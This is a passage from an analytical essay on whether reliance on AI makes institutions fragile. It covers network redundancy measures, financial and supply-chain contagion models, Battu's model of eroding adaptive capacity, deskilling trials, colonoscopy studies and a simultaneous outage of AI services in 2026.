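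Errors can be worse than outages. If the AI system gets a tenth of claims wrong for 60 days, no backlog forms and the office may not notice. Because the office doesn't know which 480 decisions are wrong, it has to recheck all 4,800, which would take the caseworker 480 days. A repaired system could recheck them in 40 days, but only if the office trusts the repair. The model also depends on the caseworker still knowing how to decide an ordinary claim, and a caseworker who has left claims to software for years may not.

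### Ulanowicz's measure of efficiency and redundancy

An office with two AI suppliers is usually safer than an office with one, but how much safer depends on how it divides its work between them. *Quantifying sustainability* (Ulanowicz, Goerner and colleagues, 2009) offers a way to score such arrangements. It applies to any network of flows, such as food between species, money between firms or decisions from AI suppliers to offices.

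Let *p*ᵢⱼ be the share of the total flow that goes from *i* to *j*, *s*ᵢ the share that leaves *i*, and *d*ⱼ the share that arrives at *j*. Then

efficiency: *E* = Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log₂[*p*ᵢⱼ/(*s*ᵢ*d*ⱼ)]

redundancy: *R* = −Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log₂[*p*ᵢⱼ²/(*s*ᵢ*d*ⱼ)]

*r* = *E*/(*E* + *R*).

*E* is the mutual information between the origin and destination of a unit of flow, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. *R* is the uncertainty that remains about each when the other is known. Efficiency in this sense does not depend on cost, so if AI halves the cost of each decision and the pattern of flows stays the same, *r* does not change.

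Suppose two offices of equal size buy decisions from two AI suppliers, and each office has a different main supplier.

| Split between main and second supplier | *E* | *R* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100:0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90:10 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| 50:50 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Ulanowicz and colleagues argue that a network with *r* near 1 is brittle and one with *r* near 0 is too disorganised to do much, so the best value lies in between. They start with a simple curve, −*r* ln *r*, which is zero at both extremes and peaks at *r* = 1/e, or about 0.37. For the two offices, that means a split of roughly 90:10. But they concede that the best balance need not fall at that point, so they add a parameter that moves the peak. Real ecosystems occupied a limited range of values, and they chose its centre, which puts the optimum at about 0.46. They set one edge of the range arbitrarily, and they warn that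 newer, more detailed food webs tend to have lower values of *r*, so 0.46 may be too high.

Their main example is a wetland in Florida, where carbon passes from prawns to alligators through fish, turtles and snakes. With all three routes open, the total flow is 102.6 milligrams of carbon per square metre per year, and *r* is 0.31. If the route through fish, the most efficient, replaced the other two, the flow would rise to 121.8 and *r* to 1. A virus that killed the fish would then stop the flow completely. If the turtles and snakes were still there, the flow might fall only from 102.6 to 99.7.

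The example shows why alternatives matter, but it also shows a fault in the measure. After the fish die, *r* is 0.39, closer to the supposed optimum than before. Ulanowicz and colleagues define a network's robustness as its total flow multiplied by its height on the curve, scaled so that the peak is 1. With the peak at 0.46, the wetland's robustness rises from about 93 to 98 when it loses its main route. A score that peaks in the middle rises whenever a network that starts on the redundant side of the peak loses an alternative.

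A worse problem arises when one AI provider serves ten offices equally. Every decision comes from the same provider, so knowing the origin doesn't help predict the destination. *E* and *r* are both zero, and the network scores as wholly redundant although no office has an alternative provider. The score is misleading because *R* adds together two kinds of uncertainty. Knowing the provider leaves 3.3 bits of uncertainty about which office a decision went to, while knowing the office leaves none about which provider it came from. Only uncertainty about the provider would reflect a choice of suppliers for the offices. Adding a single chip maker that supplies the provider, with a flow as large as the provider's own output, raises *r* to 0.38, close to 1/e, even though the network then has two single points of failure.

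Wei and Zhou (2026), in *On the existence of Ulanowicz's optimal structural resilience in complex networks*, prove that a network of two nodes can't reach the claimed optimum of 1/e, because each node can send only to the other and *r* is therefore always 1. For three or more nodes, they prove that at least one pattern of flows gives exactly 1/e. They start with a network in which every node sends equally to every other, where *r* is below 1/e, and gradually shift the flow into a one-way ring, where *r* is 1. Because *r* changes continuously, it must pass through 1/e on the way.

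The proof allows any node to send to any other, so it does not cover a fixed network with missing links. The single provider serving ten offices is such a network, and *r* stays at zero however the provider divides its service among them. Wei and Zhou find that a large network needs a few strong links and a great many weak ones to stay at 1/e. In one symmetrical version with 100 nodes, each weak link carries less than 1% as much as a strong one, but together they carry about 23% of the flow.

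This doesn't show that networks at 1/e survive more shocks, because the analysis is static and sets no limit on how much each node can carry. Those limits often affect the outcome, since a second route helps only if it has spare capacity. If both AI suppliers are already working at full capacity, losing one halves the total service, whether each office splits its work evenly between them or relies on just one.

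Wei and Zhou (2025), in *Dynamic structural resilience of international staple food trade networks*, applied the measure to trade in maize, rice, soybeans and wheat from 1986 to 2022, taking 1/e as the optimum. Rice scored best and soybeans worst. Soybean trade does look fragile, since Brazil and the United States supplied about 87% of exports in 2022. But it scored badly because *r* was too low, which the measure treats as too much redundancy. Its score improved when the researchers removed Brazil or the United States from the network, though importers who actually lost Brazil's soybeans would be in serious trouble. Wei and Zhou take these results as evidence that concentration harms resilience, but they look more like another case of the single-provider problem, in which a shipment's origin reveals little about its destination because a few exporters serve everybody. The result for rice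 is doubtful too, because the study ranks Argentina, Brazil and Ukraine as the top three rice exporters in every year it lists, although Thailand, India and Vietnam have long dominated that trade.

In *Quantifying economic sustainability*, Goerner, Lietaer and Ulanowicz (2009) extend the measure to whole economies, largely by analogy. They argue that streamlining "automatically reduces resilience". Their conclusion would follow if *E* + *R* were fixed, but a network can raise both by adding routes. In the best-scoring parts of the maize trade, both rose between 1992 and 2022. So the measure does not imply that an institution must give up redundancy to become more efficient.

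### May's stability condition

A disturbance can also spread through a network by feedback, as each part reacts to the others. Gardner and Ashby had simulated randomly connected systems of 4, 7 and 10 variables, and found that they became unstable quite suddenly as the number of connections rose. Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, worked out the rule for large systems in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972). As the Allesina Lab, a theoretical ecology group, states it, such a system is almost surely stable if

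σ√(*SC*) < 1.

*S* is the number of species, *C* is the share of possible pairs that interact, and σ is the typical strength of an interaction relative to how strongly each species regulates itself. With 100 species, a tenth of the pairs interacting and σ = 0.3, the left side is 0.95 and the system is stable. If a fifth of the pairs interact, the left side is 1.34 and the system is unstable. It would be stable again if the species affected one another less, with σ below about 0.22.

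Recovery slows near the threshold. The return time is roughly 1/(1 − σ√(*SC*)) times that of a single isolated species. It is about 3 times as long when a twentieth of the pairs interact and about 20 times as long when a tenth do. As with the backlog, the same increase adds far more time near the threshold than further from it. But May's condition covers only very small disturbances, so it doesn't show how large a shock a system would survive.

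It also assumes that interactions are random. Allesina and Tang relaxed this assumption in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* and found that predator–prey links, in which one species gains at the other's expense, stabilise a system, while competition and mutual benefit destabilise it. Predator–prey networks can be stable at any size and complexity if each pair is tightly coupled. *Emergent stability in complex network dynamics* (2023) describes a class of networks that are guaranteed to be stable if they are large and uneven, though other classes in the same study are unstable or stable only within limits.

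The kind of connection therefore matters at least as much as the number. By analogy, an AI system that sends more claims to a human reviewer whenever its error rate rises adds a stabilising link, because the extra review pushes errors back down. Two AI systems that learn from each other's decisions add a destabilising link, because an error in either can strengthen the same error in the other.

### Networks that absorb small shocks and spread large ones

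Banks lend to one another, so one bank's loss can spread to others. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) models *n* banks that each earn *a* in normal times and owe *v* to depositors, workers and the tax authority, who are paid first. This leaves each bank *a* − *v* to spare. The effect of a loss at one bank depends on whether the loss is larger or smaller than the spare money in the whole network, *n*(*a* − *v*).

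In a network of ten banks, each earns 100 and owes 95, so each has 5 to spare and the network has 50. Each also owes 100 to other banks in the network. One bank then loses 38. It covers 5 itself and falls 33 short on its debts to the others. If it borrowed equally from the other nine, each of them loses less than 4 and survives. If the banks form a ring, with each borrowing from just one other, a single creditor takes the whole loss of 33, covers 5 and passes on 28 to its own creditor. Seven banks default, including the first, before the remaining loss is small enough for the next bank to cover.

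A loss of 80 is more than the network can absorb. Spread equally, it costs each of the nine other banks over 8, and all ten default. Fewer would default if the banks were split into two separate groups of five, because the loss would not reach the second group.

| How the banks lend | Banks that default after a loss of 38 | After a loss of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Each to all the others | 1 | 10 |
| In a ring | 7 | 10 |
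| In two separate groups of five | 5 | 5 |

Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England had earlier suggested that highly connected financial networks might be "robust-yet-fragile" in this way. No pattern of lending is best for every shock. Dividing banks into separate groups limits the damage from a large loss but increases the damage from a medium one. It also shifts losses onto depositors and other senior creditors of the bank hit by the shock. After the loss of 80, they lose 55 in the divided network, compared with 30 in the fully connected one.

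When several banks suffer losses at once, smaller individual losses can bring down the network. With *p* banks hit, the threshold for each is *n*(*a* − *v*)/*p*. Losses of 38 at two banks would total 76 and bring down all ten banks in the fully connected network, although it could easily absorb either loss alone. An AI failure that hits many institutions at once would be dangerous for the same reason.

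The results depend on debts being fixed. A bank that does unexpectedly well does not pay its creditors extra, so its gains cannot offset losses elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues note that in networks where gains and losses pass on in proportion, a ring is as stable as any other regular pattern. Public offices that take on one another's overflow resemble banks in this respect, because a claim decided early does not make up for one that misses its deadline. Ten offices sharing caseworkers could handle an AI outage at one of them, but an outage at all ten would leave none with caseworkers to lend.

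### Why competing firms keep too little slack

*Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) shows that competing firms may invest too little in slack, even if slack protects whole networks and the firms have their own reasons to invest in it. The paper recounts how a fire at a Philips semiconductor plant in 2000 cut off parts that Ericsson needed for its phones. Ericsson lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales and later left the mobile phone business.

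In their model, each firm needs several specialised inputs and has a few possible suppliers for each. A given supply relationship works with probability *x*. With two inputs and two possible suppliers for each, the share of firms able to produce at one tier of the supply chain, *q*′, depends on the share *q* at the tier that supplies it:

*q*′ = [1 − (1 − *xq*)²]².

A supplier delivers if it can produce and the relationship works, which has probability *xq*. The inner square is the chance that both suppliers of an input fail, and the outer square accounts for the firm needing both inputs. Applying the formula tier by tier, starting from basic goods that are always available, gives these results.

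| Chance that a relationship works | Firms producing after 10 tiers | In a very deep chain |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 87% | 86% |
| 84% | 83% | Almost none |
| 80% | 42% | Almost none |

Elliott and colleagues call the sudden drop in output in deep chains a "precipice". In this example it occurs at about 84.4% reliability. With ten tiers the drop is steep rather than sudden, but a five-point fall in reliability still halves output. A small, general decline in reliability, from tighter credit or slower courts for example, could therefore do a lot of damage. The precipice disappears if firms can buy from any supplier that is working, because they no longer depend on particular relationships. In that case, 92% of firms could still produce when relationships work 80% of the time.

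AI could raise or lower the precipice for a supply chain. If AI becomes a third essential input that each firm gets through specific suppliers, the precipice rises to about 90%, and a chain that was safe at 88% is no longer safe. If AI instead helps firms find a third supplier for each of their two inputs, the precipice falls to about 65%.

A planner who cared about total output would never leave the network close to the precipice, because a little more investment there brings an enormous gain. Individual firms do not receive most of that gain. A firm that strengthens its supply relationships also protects its customers, and their customers, who pay nothing for the protection. A firm whose own suppliers are very reliable can invest less itself. High profits attract new firms, and the added competition lowers profits, which gives each firm less reason to spend money on avoiding interruptions.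 Elliott and colleagues find that, over a range of costs and profits, this process leaves the network right at the precipice. Even firms that expect a shock may not invest more, because none gains enough from doing so alone.

This is a theoretical result, and in the same model sufficiently productive networks stay safely away from the edge. But the incentive problem is easy to see in AI supply. Suppose a backup data centre would cost a provider $3 million a year and prevent a once-in-ten-years outage that costs the provider $10 million and its customers $50 million. The backup would save the provider an average of $1 million a year, and the provider and its customers together $6 million. The provider won't build it unless customers pay for it or the contract makes the provider cover their losses. Contracts can solve only part of the problem, because customers find it hard to check how well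 a supplier has prepared for an outage that hasn't happened yet.

### Slack required by law

Governments already require banks to hold more spare capacity than they would choose. In the working-paper version of their study, Acemoglu and colleagues explain that banks might hold too little because they consider how their failure would affect their immediate creditors, but not the rest of the network. The international Basel III standards, agreed after the 2008 crisis, require banks to have common equity worth at least 4.5% of their risk-weighted assets. This shareholders' money absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Banks must also hold a buffer of 2.5%, which they can use in bad times if they accept limits on dividends and bonuses. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricts connections as well, by limiting how much a large bank can have at stake with any single counterparty.

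In the ten-bank example, if such a rule made each bank keep 9 to spare instead of 5, the network could absorb 90. In the fully connected version, the loss of 80 would then bring down one bank instead of ten. But mandatory buffers cost money in every normal year, and they help only if institutions are willing to use them. When the pandemic began in 2020, supervisors encouraged banks to draw on their buffers, but some banks seemed reluctant in case investors saw it as a sign of weakness.

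For an office that runs on AI, the nearest equivalent to a capital rule would be a minimum fallback capacity. This would be harder to enforce, because accountants can't count the ability to decide claims by hand the way they count equity, and that ability, unlike equity, declines when it isn't used. It might still be cheap. To get through a 60-day AI outage without breaking its 30-day deadline, the small benefits office would need to be able to decide 40 claims a day by hand. That would take four caseworkers instead of one, and the office would still save six of its original ten salaries.

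## Whether using AI erodes the human ability to adapt

Keeping a minimum number of caseworkers would protect the benefits office only if they could still decide claims. Even that would not be enough if the legislature rewrote the eligibility rules, because somebody would then have to turn an unfamiliar law into a working procedure. The ability to do this is called adaptive capacity, and people may lose it without practice. In a model from September 2026, AI use could wear this capacity down to a point from which it does not recover. In trials, some ways of using AI have weakened people's unaided work and others have improved it, but no study has yet observed such a point.

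### Battu's model of adaptive capacity

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, treats adaptive capacity as a stock, *z*, that runs from 0 to 1. People renew it by exploring, which means diagnosing problems themselves, trying alternatives and revising them. It decays when they stop. Let *a* be how intensively an institution uses AI, from 0 to 1, and *s* how much its people explore. Then

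*s* = *s*₀ − α*a*

d*z*/d*t* = η*sz*ᵞ(1 − *z*) − ρ(1 − *s*)*z*.

Here *s*₀ is the amount of exploration without AI, and α is the amount that AI use displaces. α is positive when AI replaces people's own search and diagnosis (substitutive use) and negative when it increases them (complementary use). In the second equation, η sets how fast exploration builds capacity and ρ how fast capacity decays. Exploration has increasing returns because the exponent γ is greater than 1, so an hour of it builds more capacity in a strong team than in a weak one. Battu's reason is that a weak team lacks the mentors, routines and institutional memory that turn experience into lasting skill.

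The paper's benchmark sets η = 4, ρ = 1, γ = 2, *s*₀ = 0.85 and α = 0.60. Capacity then stays constant at zero, or wherever

*z*(1 − *z*) = (1 − *s*)/(4*s*).

The left side can't exceed ¼. The right side exceeds ¼ once exploration falls below 0.5, which happens when AI use rises above (0.85 − 0.5)/0.60, or about 0.58. Above that level of AI use, capacity declines towards zero wherever it starts. Below it, the equation has two solutions. Capacity settles at the higher one unless it is below the lower one, in which case it keeps falling.

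| AI use | Exploration | Where capacity settles | Threshold for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | No recovery |

The threshold matters most to an institution that has relied heavily on AI and wants to cut back. If it gives up AI completely, it recovers as long as its remaining capacity is above about 0.05, but if it only halves its use, from 1 to 0.5, it needs at least 0.29. The trap is therefore much stronger under a partial reversal, which most managers would choose.

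Battu doesn't say how long a unit of time is. If it is a year, capacity would halve in about eight months without any exploration. An office that started at 0.95 and moved straight to full AI use would fall below 0.29 after a little over two years, and below 0.05 after about five. Between those points, halving its AI use would slow the decline without stopping it. Giving up AI would still restore capacity, but the climb from 0.10 to 0.90 would take almost six years. The office could also retrain its staff until capacity passed 0.29, and then continue using AI at half intensity.

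### A loss that may not show

An institution with little adaptive capacity can still do familiar work well. In Battu's model, each institution sits in a "basin", a routine that works well enough for small changes to make things worse. To reach a better routine it has to cross a barrier made up of retraining, new equipment and coordination. Experimentation jolts the institution about at random, and higher capacity means bigger jolts. It escapes at a rate of roughly

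*r* ≈ *K* exp(−κΔ*V*/*Dz*),

where Δ*V* is the height of the barrier, κ is the pull of the existing routine, *D* is the strength of experimentation, and *K* changes only slowly with *z*.

If κΔ*V*/*D* is 3, a fall in capacity from 0.95 to 0.70 cuts the escape rate to about a third, and a fall from 0.95 to 0.30 cuts it to about one nine-hundredth. If the barrier is twice as high, the fall to 0.70 cuts the rate to about a tenth. As in the backlog model, later losses of capacity do far more harm than earlier ones. The benefits office might process ordinary claims as fast as ever and discover the problem only when the law changed.

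The exponential form is less reliable than the direction of the effect. It comes from the physics of particles crossing a barrier by random motion, whereas a manager can often see a better routine and plan how to reach it. But planning a move to an unfamiliar routine also takes people who can diagnose problems and test solutions, so lower capacity should still make the move harder.

The model also implies that users will adopt too much substitutive AI, because they receive all of the immediate productivity gain while some of the value of adaptive capacity goes to others, such as the next employer of a well-trained caseworker. Battu illustrates this with an invented benefit curve and gives capacity a weight of 0.035 for users and 0.58 for society. Under those assumptions, society does best when AI use is about 0.47 and capacity is 0.75. Users do best at full use, where capacity collapses and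 society ends up with about 13% less than it could have had. The size of this gap follows entirely from the chosen weights. An employer that kept its staff for whole careers and expected the rules to change often would value their ability to adapt more highly.

### How much depends on the assumptions

None of these figures comes from data, and Battu describes them as illustrations. The assumption of increasing returns matters most. Changing only γ from its benchmark value gives very different results.

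| γ | AI use at which high capacity disappears | Threshold if AI use returns to 0 | Threshold if AI use falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never (capacity is 0.25 under full use) | None | None |
| 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.24 | No recovery |

With γ at 1, there is no trap, because capacity regrows from any level above zero. With γ at 1.5, an office that gave up AI would recover even from almost complete collapse. The right value probably varies with an institution's surroundings. An office that can borrow trainers from the next town does not need its own mentors to start rebuilding, so its returns may be close to constant. Strongly increasing returns are more plausible if every office in the country has lost its mentors at once.

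Battu's other paper from the same month shows how much difference the feedback makes. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), AI narrows people's search around the first answer it supplies, and the effect fades after they stop using it. The same amount of help leaves more narrowing if it comes before people have explored for themselves, provided they build up alternatives faster than the narrowing fades. As a simple precaution, the benefits office could ask caseworkers to record their own view of a claim before they see the AI system's.

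People may not regain a lost skill even if they could steadily relearn it. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population in which each person's skill rises with unaided practice and erodes with AI use, and people tend to copy whoever is doing better. Experts adopt AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than their own. But once everyone has lost their skill, anyone who gives up AI does badly at first and often goes back to it before others see a reason to follow. In the main example, where skills take about five times as long to adapt as people take to reconsider their choice, the population stays with AI as long as AI-assisted work is worth more than 32% as much as an expert's unaided work.

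Doubling the speed of relearning raises that limit to 0.49. The speed of forgetting doesn't affect the limit, but faster forgetting makes a population easier to tip into dependence. A temporary rise in the value of AI-assisted work can tip it. In Lambiotte's simulations, that value rose from 0.6 to 1.2, as it might during a period of low prices, and later returned to 0.6. The population stayed dependent if the value had stayed high for about 16 rounds of reconsideration, or roughly four months if people reconsider every week.

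*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) presents a closely related model that adds an effect working against lock-in. As more people use the same AI tools, AI-assisted work becomes less original, which makes unaided work more valuable again. In the model's simplest version, lock-in occurs only if the erosion of skill outweighs this loss of originality. The effect may protect novelists and designers, but it does little for the benefits office, because a correct decision is just as useful when it resembles other correct decisions. Both models also leave out employers, who can pay people to relearn a skill during the months when they are still bad at it.

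Battu's results reverse if AI complements exploration. Suppose the office replaces a tool that supplies answers with one that has the caseworker enter a diagnosis before it shows competing ones. If full use of the new tool adds 0.10 to exploration instead of removing 0.60, capacity settles at about 0.99 and the threshold for recovery falls to about 0.01. An office whose capacity had fallen to 0.03 would then recover if it switched to the new tool, but would keep declining if it gave up AI altogether.

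### What trials of AI assistance have found

In most trials, people do better work while they have AI. The results vary more once it is taken away, and much of that variation corresponds to whether people used AI as a substitute for their own work or as a complement to it.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants a series of fraction problems. One randomly chosen group could ask a chatbot that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. In an experiment with 354 recruits, the AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%. Some of that gap probably came from how participants were screened, since weak participants in the AI group could pass the screening by copying answers. When the researchers screened 667 new recruits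 with an unaided test, the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%.

Participants who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison is weaker than the main one, although the groups had done about equally well on the unaided pretest. The sessions lasted around 15 minutes, and nobody earned more for a correct answer. Some participants may have lost patience rather than skill, and in the smaller experiment the AI group skipped more of the final problems.

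Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned around a thousand high-school students to practise mathematics without AI, with a GPT-4 tutor that gave answers freely, or with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints. According to Fan's (2026) review, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, students whose tutor gave answers did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. Students who got hints did 127% better in practice, with no detectable loss in the exam. This is good evidence that a tool's design can change its effect on learning, at least among teenagers learning mathematics.

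Professionals can also learn less when they use AI to pick up a new skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster. InfoQ (2026) reports that the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers, and that those who asked the AI conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored less than 40%. Again, the engineers chose how to use the AI themselves.

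Other trials found benefits that lasted after people stopped using the AI. In a study of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes (2026), which Fan also describes, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise empathic communication while an AI system evaluated and guided them, and their skill improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a very large effect. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm to later unaided work and a modest improvement among less educated participants.

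There is much less evidence about longer periods. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 students a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI-reliant practice were associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those on the rosters of elite contests. The study suggests that contests which prohibit AI select people who use it to improve their practice. People who expect a test without AI may also have more reason to learn.

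Fan concludes that this evidence can't support a claim about whole populations in either direction. It is also only indirect evidence about adaptive capacity, because most of these trials tested people on the kind of task they had just practised. The stock in Battu's model is the ability to deal with a task that has changed. Battu proposes a better test, in which groups reach the same level of AI use through different histories and then face an unfamiliar problem. If their histories don't affect how they perform, the model is unnecessary. If they do, and retraining closes the gap, there is a much stronger case that the stock exists and erodes.

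### Two studies of colonoscopy

Doctors provide some of the best evidence from ordinary work, because hospitals already record how often they find growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot polyps. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

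After introducing AI, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, The Hospitalist reports. This makes it less likely that doctors kept the difficult patients for one method. But the before-and-after comparison wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or season could explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. They may instead have paid less attention when working without the software.

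A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, measured how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
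| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. This is reassuring but not decisive. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI had not helped them detect more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

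Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation for the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients when they were tested without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss might therefore fade after AI is withdrawn, as it does in Battu's model without increasing returns. If so, hospitals should worry more about the days when the system is unavailable than about permanent damage. Neither study lasted long enough, or involved heavy enough AI use, to rule out a tipping point.

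### Who will become experienced?

An institution can lose adaptive capacity even if its staff forget nothing, because experienced people retire. Suppose a tenth of the benefits office's 15 remaining caseworkers leave each year and it hires nobody. After six years it has eight, and it can't hire people with six years' experience unless another office has trained them.

Young workers seem to be having more trouble getting into occupations exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. Among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations, employment is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment among people the same age in less exposed work. Older, more experienced workers have not fallen behind in this way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the gap has kept widening since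 they first documented it in August 2025, but they find no widespread job losses across the economy.

AI may not explain the whole gap, because some of the trouble in these occupations began before chatbots were widely used, as the title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) indicates.

The absence of beginners matters for a firm's ability to adapt, whatever the cause. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money at once and keeps its experts, so its output may hold up for years. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, calls this "capability masking". Managers see plausible AI output and conclude that it has replaced the human ability behind it. Rohde's argument is conceptual and presents no new data. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models the delay between losing capability and losing output. In one simulated firm, the capacity to handle tasks that are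 new to its AI tools starts falling a decade before output does, and drops to 47% of its 2022 level by 2050.

These forecasts assume that firms will keep needing people for the unfamiliar tasks. Hiring data also can't establish that young people are failing to learn. Someone who would once have joined a large firm may be learning more at a small one with AI help, or gaining experience in an occupation that will matter more. But the data do show fewer young people entering the jobs that used to produce experienced staff in AI-exposed fields. Unless those who enter learn faster or stay longer, these fields will have fewer experienced people in the 2030s.

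### Can AI supply the adaptive capacity instead?

In Battu's escape formula, only human capacity helps an institution reach a new routine, so an AI system that found one by itself would add nothing. That assumption is hard to defend in late 2026, when AI agents can rewrite large programs in days and do a growing share of research. The ability to adapt may be moving from people to AI systems, with no loss to the institution as a whole.

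The most direct evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well AI models choose experiments. Each of its eight tasks set a problem in AI research, such as selecting training data. A model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same one throughout, wrote the code. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked with the same coding agent and the same limit on computing time. To reach a given score, the best expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and cost about 30 times as much. The efficiency of leading models on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

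Diagnosis, trial and revision are what Battu means by exploration, so this is a serious objection to any claim that less human exploration makes an institution less able to adapt. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature, but the human experts produced none either. That the models only recombined known methods does little to weaken the objection, because most adaptation in a benefits office would also consist of recombining known methods.

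The conditions of the test limit the result more seriously. Every task came with a clear score and quick feedback. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. The lower figure understates the model's efficiency because the experts could see the score, and with only four tasks the fall was not statistically significant. The benchmark also assigned the problems, so it did not test who was better at choosing one. According to *rTaste* (2026), a risk assessment of AI agents at four leading laboratories found no evidence that any laboratory relied on them to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

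Suppose the legislature rewrites the rules on housing support. An AI system could draft a new procedure, run it on last year's claims and list every household whose result changed, perhaps in an afternoon, while the old office would have needed weeks. If officials have a set of correctly decided cases to check the procedure against, AI can supply the missing capacity to adapt, and the new office may adapt better than the old one. Fewer people would need to know how to do the whole job by hand.

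Adapting is harder when nobody agrees on what a correct decision is. Suppose a new law gives support to "stable households" but doesn't specify whether two friends who share a flat qualify. The AI system can propose several readings and predict how many people each would affect, but officials or courts still have to choose one. If they have lost touch with how claimants live, they may approve a procedure that passes every test case but fails a kind of family missing from the tests. More efficient experiments won't reveal the problem until somebody thinks to look for it.

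AI also can't provide this capacity during a shock that takes the AI away. In the model, suppose the office's staff have a capacity of 0.05 and its AI system adds 0.90. While the system works, the office adapts as readily as it did when its staff alone had 0.95. If the supplier goes bankrupt and the system shuts down, the office has only 0.05 with which to find a new way of working. With the barrier in the earlier example, it would practically never find one. An independent AI system would solve this if the office could start using it quickly. A replacement built on the same flawed AI model might repeat the mistake the office was trying to correct.

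For those cases, the office would need a few people who regularly work through unfamiliar claims without AI, and some beginners to replace them when they retire, even though it wouldn't otherwise need either group on an ordinary day.

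## Whether shared dependence on AI makes failures spread

If the benefits office buys a second AI system from a different supplier, both systems may still run in the same data centre, where one power cut could stop them both, or they may make the same mistakes. If AI agents can see one another's work, one agent's bad shortcut may also spread to the rest. An office has to guard against each of these risks separately. For example, renting computers from two companies doesn't stop both models from making the same mistake.

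### ChatGPT, Claude and Grok fail together

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed for some users at the same time. Outages at single AI services are common, but Walker noted that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) that it was unusual for all three to go down at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations.

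| Service | Stated cause | Times (Pacific) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | A routing error | About 7:43 to 8:17 a.m., with more errors later |
| Claude (Anthropic) | An infrastructure issue | Over by 9:16 a.m. |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee | About three and a half hours for some services |

eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* calculates that all three services had trouble at once for 93 minutes. That is exactly the time from OpenAI's first error to Anthropic's recovery, so it seems to count ChatGPT as affected throughout. Up to OpenAI's first fix, the overlap was only 34 minutes.

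According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, the companies have identified no common cause. OpenAI's routing error seems to have little in common with SpaceXAI's outage in Memphis. But SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so the Memphis failure also affected other organisations. Anthropic's phrase "infrastructure issue" could refer to a fault at a shared host or one of its own.

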